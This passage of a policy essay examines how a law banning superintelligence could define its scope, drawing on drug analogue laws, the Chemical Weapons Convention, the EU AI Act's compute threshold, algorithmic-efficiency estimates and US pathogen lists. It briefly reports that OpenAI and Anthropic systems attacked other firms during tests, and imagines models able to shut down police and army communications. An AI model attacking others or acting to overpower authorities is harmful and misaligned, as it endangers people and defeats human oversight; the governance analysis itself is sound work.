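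The chemistry is similar to that of the Western Novichok proposal, but the consequences of drawing the class too widely are much worse. If the Novichok families include a harmless molecule, a laboratory has some extra forms to fill in, but under the fentanyl rule somebody may go to prison. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the class-wide fentanyl ban exposes people to federal prosecution even over a substance with no potential for abuse. Some federal officials told the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, that listing substances one at a time makes such mistakes less likely, because the government then needs evidence about each. An expert commission can draw its annex broadly when the annex only triggers reporting, but has to be much more careful when people can be convicted on the basis of it.

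### Two attempts to close the gap

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 to try to stop chemists from designing around the drug schedules. The Act covers a substance intended for human consumption if its chemical structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a drug in the two strictest schedules, and treats it like a drug in the strictest one. Each drug in those two schedules thus became an example of what Congress meant to ban, and unlisted substances are judged by their similarity to it.

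The Justice Department finds it burdensome to prove that an unlisted drug is sufficiently like a listed one, because each case raises "complex chemical and scientific issues", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Some synthetic drugs may escape the Analogue Act because their effects are unpredictable or imitate more than one class of drug. The DEA still felt it had to issue 17 emergency bans on relatives of fentanyl, which suggests that the Act alone was not enough. Federal officials also told the GAO they feared that prosecuting unlisted substances as analogues would not deter people from creating new ones.

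The UK went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It bans the production and supply, for human consumption, of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", meaning one that alters mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act lists exemptions, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A substance doesn't have to resemble a known drug to be covered, so a chemist can't avoid the ban by altering a few atoms if the new molecule still has the effect.

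The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the open sale of new psychoactive substances largely ended. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Use among adults fell considerably. But street dealers took over part of the trade, and new substances kept appearing. Government laboratories identified eight in 2016/17, the same number as the year before and twice as many as in each of the two years before that. These counts are small and the samples came from different places each year, so they show at most that innovation didn't stop. The Home Office was also assessing its own law, and there was no comparison group because the ban applied to the whole country at once.

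Innovation has probably continued partly because the UK kept its older list. Drugs listed under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 carry heavier penalties, so there can still be an advantage in inventing an unlisted substance. Listing a drug can also remove a prohibition. In December 2016 the government's drug advisers recommended temporary listing for several substances, including the sedative etizolam, but the minister refused. The 2016 Act makes it a crime to possess the drugs it covers in prison, but it exempts drugs on the older list, and temporary listing carries no possession offence. Temporary listing would therefore have made it legal for prisoners to possess these substances.

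Defendants could no longer argue that their product wasn't on the list. Instead, they argued that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, or that the prosecution had not proved that nitrous oxide or a particular synthetic cannabinoid was psychoactive. The courts ruled against them, but the prosecution has to match each sample to a reference substance, and a new compound needs laboratory tests first.

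### Testing the chemical precedent

A supporter of a general ban with an annex might argue that the Convention's general words cover unlisted chemicals because they depend on purpose rather than on the molecule. On this argument, a ban on superintelligence could also have general words that cover what its annex omits, so an incomplete annex would leave no gap in the ban.

The claim about unlisted chemicals is legally correct. The Convention's general wording has also adapted well. It does not mention terrorists, but after the attacks of September 2001 the member states used the Convention against chemical terrorism without amending it. However, making a poison illegal through broad wording does not ensure enforcement. After the Navalny poisoning, the UK and 44 other states put four specific questions to Russia under the treaty's procedures. Kelle describes Russia's reply as a long set of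 documents that did not answer them, and no state had demanded an inspection by the time he was writing.

The criterion depends mainly on purpose, but it also relies on the rule on types and quantities. Because inspectors cannot read a director's mind, they need something they can measure, such as the amount of a chemical in the store. The criterion would be far weaker if a state only had to name a peaceful purpose.

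The comparison with superintelligence is the weak part of the argument. A nerve agent in a sealed flask harms nobody until someone releases it, so it makes sense to ask what its owner wants it for. A system that can defeat a government may be dangerous whatever its developer intended. If legality depended only on purpose, a company that built such a system to cure cancer would be innocent, and most AI companies would describe their aims in similar terms.

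Clause 1 of the invented statute could serve as the general purpose criterion, with capability in place of purpose. The better precedent is the UK's 2016 drug law, which also depends on what a thing is capable of. That law worked tolerably well in court, but chemists can test a drug safely in a laboratory dish, and a second sample of the same molecule has the same properties. Neither is true of an AI system's power to defeat the police. A capability criterion would therefore cover the right systems in law, but nobody could be sure in advance which systems those are.

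In addition to the list, the law could consider the developer's aim, as ControlAI's draft does. It would then cover a company that openly pursues superintelligence with very little compute. Covering a company that built superintelligence by accident would require a separate rule, such as the draft's rule on recklessness.

The rule on types and quantities may be the part most worth copying. A developer would declare what a system is for, and inspectors would check whether the training fits. If a company says it is building a program to read X-rays but trains it to break into computer networks, the mismatch is evidence that inspectors can use before the system is finished. But the rule works best for narrow systems, because almost any training is consistent with a "general-purpose assistant", which is what the largest developers sell.

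The Schedules suggest, by analogy, that a compute figure is a sensible trigger for reporting but a poor definition of the crime. Large training runs have many legitimate commercial uses, so they resemble the chemicals in Schedule 3 much more than the nerve agents in Schedule 1. The Convention lets factories make Schedule 3 chemicals for permitted purposes and uses the list to decide what to monitor.

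### When a dangerous system falls below the figures

Suppose the company that planned to stay under the annex's compute figure finishes its training run without exceeding that figure. The model scores 45, which is below the other figure too. An outside team then gives the model better tools and discovers that the model can shut down police and army communications and keep them down. Assume any court would agree that this meets clause 1.

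If the ban covers only what the annex describes, the company has committed no crime. The commission can lower its figures, but the change takes 90 days, and clause 1 punishes people who *develop* such a system, which the company has already done. Its lawyers could dispute whether running the finished model still counts as developing it. The DEA could learn from each new relative of fentanyl and ban it before the next one arrived, but the commission may not get another chance after someone develops a system that meets clause 1.

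If the annex is illustrative, the system is illegal because it fits the prohibition's general wording. Convicting the company is harder because clause 1 requires it to have acted knowingly, and staying under both figures is good evidence that it didn't know. But any further development after the outside team reports its findings would be a knowing breach. The invented statute doesn't let a court order the system shut down without first finding someone guilty, though it ought to.

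The result under a presumption depends on whether it also covers systems below the figures. If only systems above the figures are presumed illegal, the presumption doesn't apply here, and the prosecution must prove its case in the ordinary way. If systems below the figures are presumed legal, the company starts with an advantage, but the team's findings can overcome it. A legislature could make the presumption of legality conclusive, and AI companies would probably ask it to. The annex would then protect the company as completely as an exhaustive list would.

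An annex that only triggers inspection leaves clause 1 in force, so the system is illegal and the company can again argue that it didn't know. The earlier problem here is detection. The model was too small for the company to have to declare it, no inspector visited, and the government found out only because an outside team happened to look. It would help to require anyone who learns that a system may meet clause 1 to tell the commission at once, regardless of the figures. This would place almost no burden on most developers, because they would never have anything to report.

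## Delegating a single number: the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a working example of a delegated compute threshold. Lawmakers wrote a broad standard and one number into the Act and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change the number. A model above the threshold remains legal, but its provider takes on extra duties. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against cyberattacks.

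### From a broad standard to 10²⁵

The extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a company releases a better model, so an unchanged model could in principle stop meeting it.

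Providers need a test they can apply before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes the main training run, fine-tuning (later training on selected material) and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another AI system writes).

The figure was already in an earlier draft of the Act, copied in Algolia's *Article 52a*, before its articles were renumbered. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10²⁵ to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The negotiators did not expect the figure to last, since Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

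The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A fairly small model that millions of people use, or that can operate other software on its own, might qualify.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a decision by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert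 bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointment only in June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for most of the first year.

### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators of capability by delegated act, a measure that changes or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official answers to common questions, the Commission could change the value of 10²⁵, add further thresholds, or do both. It can also change the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act.

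Under the Act, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and the law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary, so the duty would be hard to enforce against it.

Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, contains the political controls. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

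This is close to clause 3 of the invented statute, which gives the legislature 90 days to reject a new figure. The EU procedure goes further by letting Parliament or the Council revoke the whole power at any time, though delegated acts already in force remain valid. Unless revoked, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the first period ends.

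### What the Commission has done so far

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act on the threshold. Its official text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵. The European Parliament and the Council could have changed the figure themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They left it unchanged, though they revised Article 97 to give the Commission new powers over other parts of the Act.

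The Commission had expert advice to raise the threshold. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, gathered a pool of outside experts and released six of their studies in October 2025, as the European Commission (2025) announced. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the authorities to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

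Their complaint suggests that more than 20 models would exceed 10²⁵, but an exact count is hard to get. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk but does not seem to have done so yet. Companies rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3 405B.

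The Commission has been much quicker to change a compute threshold that is set in its own guidelines rather than in the Act. This lower threshold is used to decide which models are general-purpose. The consultation draft of April 2025 proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines of 18 July use 10²³, so the threshold rose tenfold in about three months without a delegated act or a chance for Parliament to object. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Non-binding guidelines are tolerable for deciding who must file documents, but in a criminal law they would leave the boundary of the offence in a text that courts could ignore.

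Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, after the two companies' systems had attacked other firms during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

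### A model four per cent over the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens, mostly to draft and translate official documents in all the EU's languages. The main run takes

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold. The company is unhappy with the Maltese and decides to improve it. Generating synthetic text takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and fine-tuning takes another 3 × 10²³. The total will be 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

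Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks begin when it approves the extra work. It could first check its figure against a second estimate based on the hardware, which Erben and colleagues recommend reporting. This estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually reach. For 4,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 75 days at 40% of top speed, the result is again about 1.04 × 10²⁵. At 38%, it would be 9.85 × 10²⁴ and the company would not have to notify the Commission on account of its compute, so a small error in one engineering estimate can change a model's legal class.

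The company decides to notify the Commission and contest the classification. Its notification must include arguments showing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines let a provider argue from what the model can do. Because the model is already trained, the company can test it. It submits results showing that the model is far behind the leading systems at programming, hacking and biology, and explains that much of the training went into languages with few speakers.

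A company that planned a much larger run from the start would be in a worse position. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run begins. The two-week deadline could then pass before the model is trained, when the company has only forecasts and results from smaller models.

The Commission might still reject the document company's case, because nearly every provider just above the line could now argue that its model is behind the best systems. That argument seems sufficient, since high-impact capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, and the frontier has moved a long way since lawmakers settled on 10²⁵. But if the Commission accepted it each time, it would exempt most models just above the line and in effect raise the threshold without a delegated act. If it also requires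 something unusual about the model, such as the emphasis on small languages, it will keep supervising some models that it has little reason to worry about.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk and the company takes on the extra duties, though it can go on selling the model. A company whose model the Commission has individually designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Read literally, that right doesn't extend to a company that failed to rebut the presumption, even if its model looks ordinary a year later.

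### Arguments over a rebuttable number

Regulators have to sort models before they know much about them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for this because it is known early and correlates with capability and risk. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold mostly spares small companies. The threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and the rebuttal and designation procedures are meant to correct misclassifications.

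CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* argues that compute thresholds may favour particular technologies and business models while failing to reflect the real level of risk. The law does let the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first. A provider must also notify the Commission if its small model matches the leading ones, but it would have to recognise this itself, with no numerical threshold to go by.

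Even Erben and colleagues, who favour a compute threshold, accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Systems such as OpenAI's o1 gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering a question, which the training total excludes. Article 51(3) partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to add other measures, and the Joint Research Centre's experts have proposed several. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* would combine capability triggers with safety tests, and CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to count users. These measures could improve the classification of finished models,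 but they can't replace a figure that is known before training.

Providers may also design their training to keep the official compute total low. Erben and colleagues would therefore count all computation that directly contributes to changes in the model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies, and would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This should deter crude under-reporting, but it will do less against training methods that the people writing the counting rules did not foresee.

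The hardest disagreement is over whether the threshold should rise or fall. Improving algorithms are a reason to lower it. But regulators have reason to raise it if they can examine only a limited number of models and society learns to cope with the older ones. Erben and colleagues resolve this by using the threshold to identify frontier models rather than a fixed level of danger. One of their options would automatically set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

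### What a ban could borrow

That option would undermine a ban on superintelligence. If the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. Once somebody trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the limit would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, so companies could raise it by training larger models. A ban is meant to prevent systems that could defeat human authorities, and such a system is no less dangerous when a competitor has built a larger one. The expert commission would need to tie the limit to an absolute level of capability, which would usually mean lowering it as algorithms improve.

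Individual designation transfers much better. In the invented case, the model stayed under both figures but could still shut down police communications. A commission with the power to designate individual models could order the company to stop using it immediately, without first changing the annex for everyone. The panel's alerts would also be useful, though a ban should require the commission to answer them within a fixed time.

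In the EU, a provider can rebut the classification with tests of a finished model, because a mistaken classification means only some expense and paperwork. Under a ban, a company planning to exceed the compute threshold would have to make its rebuttal before training, by applying for permission and waiting for the commission's answer. It would have to argue from smaller models and its training plans. Because this evidence is weaker, the commission would presumably refuse more often.

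A presumption is also harder to justify when the penalty is prison. If the document company faces only a duty to test its model, it is fair enough to make it prove that the model is harmless. It would be much less fair to presume its engineers guilty of developing superintelligence because their chips ran at 40% of top speed rather than 38%. A compute figure could more safely support a narrower offence, such as knowingly starting a large training run without permission or hiding it from inspectors. Prosecutors could prove that offence from chip records and internal messages, and would need to show what the model could do only when charging the main offence.

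A ban would also have to state plainly that it covers systems a company keeps for its own use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the AI Act. A ban should not leave this uncertain, because a system could be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory has heard of it.

A new EU threshold can take effect within three to six months of adoption, yet the figure has stayed at 10²⁵ for more than two years, despite a recommendation to multiply it by ten. Perhaps the Commission thinks the figure is still right, or prefers to supervise a few harmless models rather than appear to relax the rules. Either would be a defensible reason to leave a reporting threshold alone. In a ban, however, an unchanged figure would gradually become laxer, so the commission that sets it should have to review it on fixed dates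 and publish its reasons even when it changes nothing.

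## How fast technical thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold left unchanged in the annex becomes laxer as training methods improve, because the same amount of compute can produce a more dangerous model. A test instead goes out of date when every new model gets nearly full marks.

### Why a compute figure ages

The best-studied cause is more efficient training. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Estimates for language models show much faster improvement.

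Thresholds based on training computation also go out of date because they leave out the extra computation that models use while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models above it, although many of the techniques then in use stopped benefiting from more computation after a certain point. None of the threshold regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to computation used while answering.

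Finally, developers can build on existing models by fine-tuning or enlarging a small one, or reusing parts of others, and can give the result better tools. A rule that counts cumulative compute, as the EU's does, covers some of this, but lowering the compute threshold is a clumsy response to better tools or longer running times.

### Three estimates of training efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, the lowest of the three main estimates for language models. It covers only pre-training, the long first run before a developer specialises the model. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimate is based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and corresponds to a halving every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months,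 which is equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by 0.297 in a year and k is 0.168, developers can reach the same capability with e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute. The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations give yearly rates of 4 and 5 times, but the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

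*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 16 to about 60 each year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the model treaty was also written. The paper uses a simpler method, which draws a line for each level of performance through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The low figure is the median of these lines, and the high figure is a weighted average. One pair of models from the Chinese Qwen family supports a high rate, since the newer model came out seven and a half months after its predecessor and did better with about a tenth of the compute.

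Critics replied that the individual lines vary far too much. Even among models with the most reliable compute estimates, the yearly rate ranges from almost no change to more than 19,000 times. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they compute for longer when answering. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts much of this and gives a final estimate of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

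These estimates also measure somewhat different things. The highest, 60 times a year, measures catch-up, or how quickly others can cheaply repeat what a leading model has done. Catch-up is often fast because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. If a ban works, there will be no superintelligence to distil, so this rate probably overstates how quickly the first one would become cheaper to build. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for abilities that an existing model already has, such as breaking into computer networks.

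*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a literature review by the research institute Epoch AI, finds estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a more cautious range of 2 to 6.

A ban might change the rate too. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a limit on the size of runs could slow progress and make new improvements harder to discover. The 2024 study judged this effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting compute limit might instead learn to make much better use of small runs. Nobody has observed the field under such a limit, so a commission would have to measure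 the rate again after the ban began.

### How often the figure would need revising

If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it will need 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years. The requirement halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months, so a commission has to revise its threshold at least that often to keep it within a factor of two of the requirement.

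| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Longest gap between revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 2 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold each year, a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the model treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery could leave a commission's threshold far too high between scheduled reviews.

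Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. The model treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored data centres, because 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days, and four years later in about nine. The commission could make that run illegal, but inspectors would have little chance of finding it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

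### Tests that stop measuring

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer tell them apart. Ho and colleagues describe a score with an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ converts any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. If α is 1, a model that improves from C = D to C = D + 1 goes from 50% to 73%. An equally large improvement from D + 3 to D + 4 raises the score only from 95% to 98%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

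When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

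When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, was released in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. That September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. An annex that set the legal limit at 80% without specifying the software would have left it unclear whether Astra was legal.

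The research group METR scores models by their time horizon, which has no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A scale without a maximum score can therefore also stop being useful, if testers don't have long enough tasks.

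Saturation would not matter if the danger began at a score below the test's maximum. A limit of 50 points could stay in place for decades if 50 reliably marked the point where a system could defeat human authorities. But if harmless models can also get top marks, the test can't distinguish them from dangerous ones, and the commission has to write a harder test and decide which score on it is dangerous.

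### What else could go in the annex

Compute remains the easiest entry to check before training, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact amount they use. To account for longer running times, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and something like 10²⁴ for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of computation during use. This seems better than capping computation during use because, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains, several organisations can run the same system without knowing about each other, and a system that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use.

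Developers can't test a model's capabilities before training it, but they can sometimes forecast its score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses older models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checks the estimates against newer models. The estimates held up well on four of six benchmarks, but the best mathematics score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A compute threshold may therefore go out of date quickly for one ability and hardly at all for another. It would be unwise to assume that estimates for hacking or deception would hold up as well as those for the four stable benchmarks.

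The annex could list research activities instead. An inspector can check some of them before a training run starts. Under the model treaty, for example, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the developer must submit its code and data for review. An outdated list of this kind is safer than an outdated compute figure because new techniques stay forbidden until the technical body approves them, though this delays harmless techniques too. The list also does little to stop a researcher from working out a better algorithm on paper or in tiny experiments.

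Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. The annex could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and computing. Accountants can determine whether a company meets that threshold before a training run begins, and the duties would apply to everything the company does, including its internal experiments, its tools and how long it lets its models run. A company could not avoid these duties by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. Evidence that efficiency gains are largest in big training runs is another reason to focus on the companies that spend the most.

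Developer size is a poor boundary for a ban, because a small firm can download a strong model and improve it, and every gain in efficiency lets smaller firms do more. A spending threshold therefore also goes out of date, though perhaps more slowly than a FLOP threshold, since the leading companies keep increasing their budgets. It works best for deciding which developers to inspect regularly. The ban itself has to cover everyone, and a compute threshold could still require small developers to report unusually large runs.

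### Would faster revision solve the problem?

A commission that can change its figure every three months could in principle keep up with a 16-fold yearly fall, but it would also have to know what the new figure should be. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel lower the compute limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. They want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This is a sensible way to track the rate of change, but it cannot establish the right starting point, which nobody knows. If the first figure is a hundred times too high, the commission can update it on schedule for years and still have a limit that is unsafe.

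Measuring the rate of AI progress also takes time. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the rate, their method usually detected it within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just short of the factor of two they had chosen as the trigger. A commission that applied this rule mechanically would have missed that acceleration and could have tightened the law in response to false alarms.

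Frequent changes also reduce legal certainty for developers, because the threshold may change during a long training run. The law could apply whatever threshold was in force on the first day of training, but companies would then hurry to start long runs just before each revision. Even if the threshold is kept current, chips keep accumulating during a ban, so a country that starts later can catch up faster. In an illustrative model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has paused, but less than six months if it starts after two years of pause.

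It may be better to revise less often and set each figure low enough to last. Suppose the commission in the invented statute reviews its compute figure every six months, and each change takes effect after 90 days. Each figure then has to remain safe until its replacement takes effect, about nine months after the measurements behind it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the commission should set the figure 3^0.75 ≈ 2.3 times below its estimate of the dangerous level. The margin rises to 3.8 if the yearly factor is 6, and to 8 if it is 16, before any allowance for error in the estimate itself. A margin that large would catch more harmless models, but a company could plan a six-month training run without guessing what the limit will be halfway through.

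## Listing things or listing activities: US rules for dangerous pathogens

An annex can describe the AI system itself, with a compute figure or a test score, or it can describe activities, as the UK bill does with its accelerants. The US government has used both methods for dangerous pathogens. It lists organisms and toxins that people must register to hold, and those who hold them without registering can go to prison. It also describes kinds of experiments it considers too risky, and enforces these restrictions mainly by withholding research money.

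### The select agent list

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from an American supplier of microbes. No law prohibited him from owning the bacteria, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The next year Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer, but a laboratory that kept a listed agent without transferring it did not have to register. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium, but the answer it received was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession.

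The legislation sets a broad standard and delegates the listing of agents. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to list every agent and toxin with the "potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, how it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The text on FindLaw also requires the secretary to consult scientific experts and to review the list every two years, or more often if needed. The agriculture secretary keeps a second list for animal and plant diseases and, under the U.S. Code, must weigh the harm of listing an agent against the risk of leaving it off. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme for the two departments.

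The first list, in 1997, had 42 agents and toxins, and by 2015 there were 65. In 2005 officials added the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, in a form that did not exist until scientists reconstructed it. On 17 December 2024 the two departments removed five agents, effective 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can make people ill. APHIS reported that the working group behind the review considered the damage each agent does, the treatments available, and whether listing held back research on solutions. The last factor probably mattered, because anyone developing a better livestock vaccine has to handle the bacteria.

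The Federal Register (2024) records that the agriculture department began this review within two years of completing the last one, so the two-year rule allows more than two years between finished reviews. That is tolerable for pathogens, because plague, for example, is about as dangerous now as it was in 1997. But a compute threshold would be far too lax if it went two years without an update.

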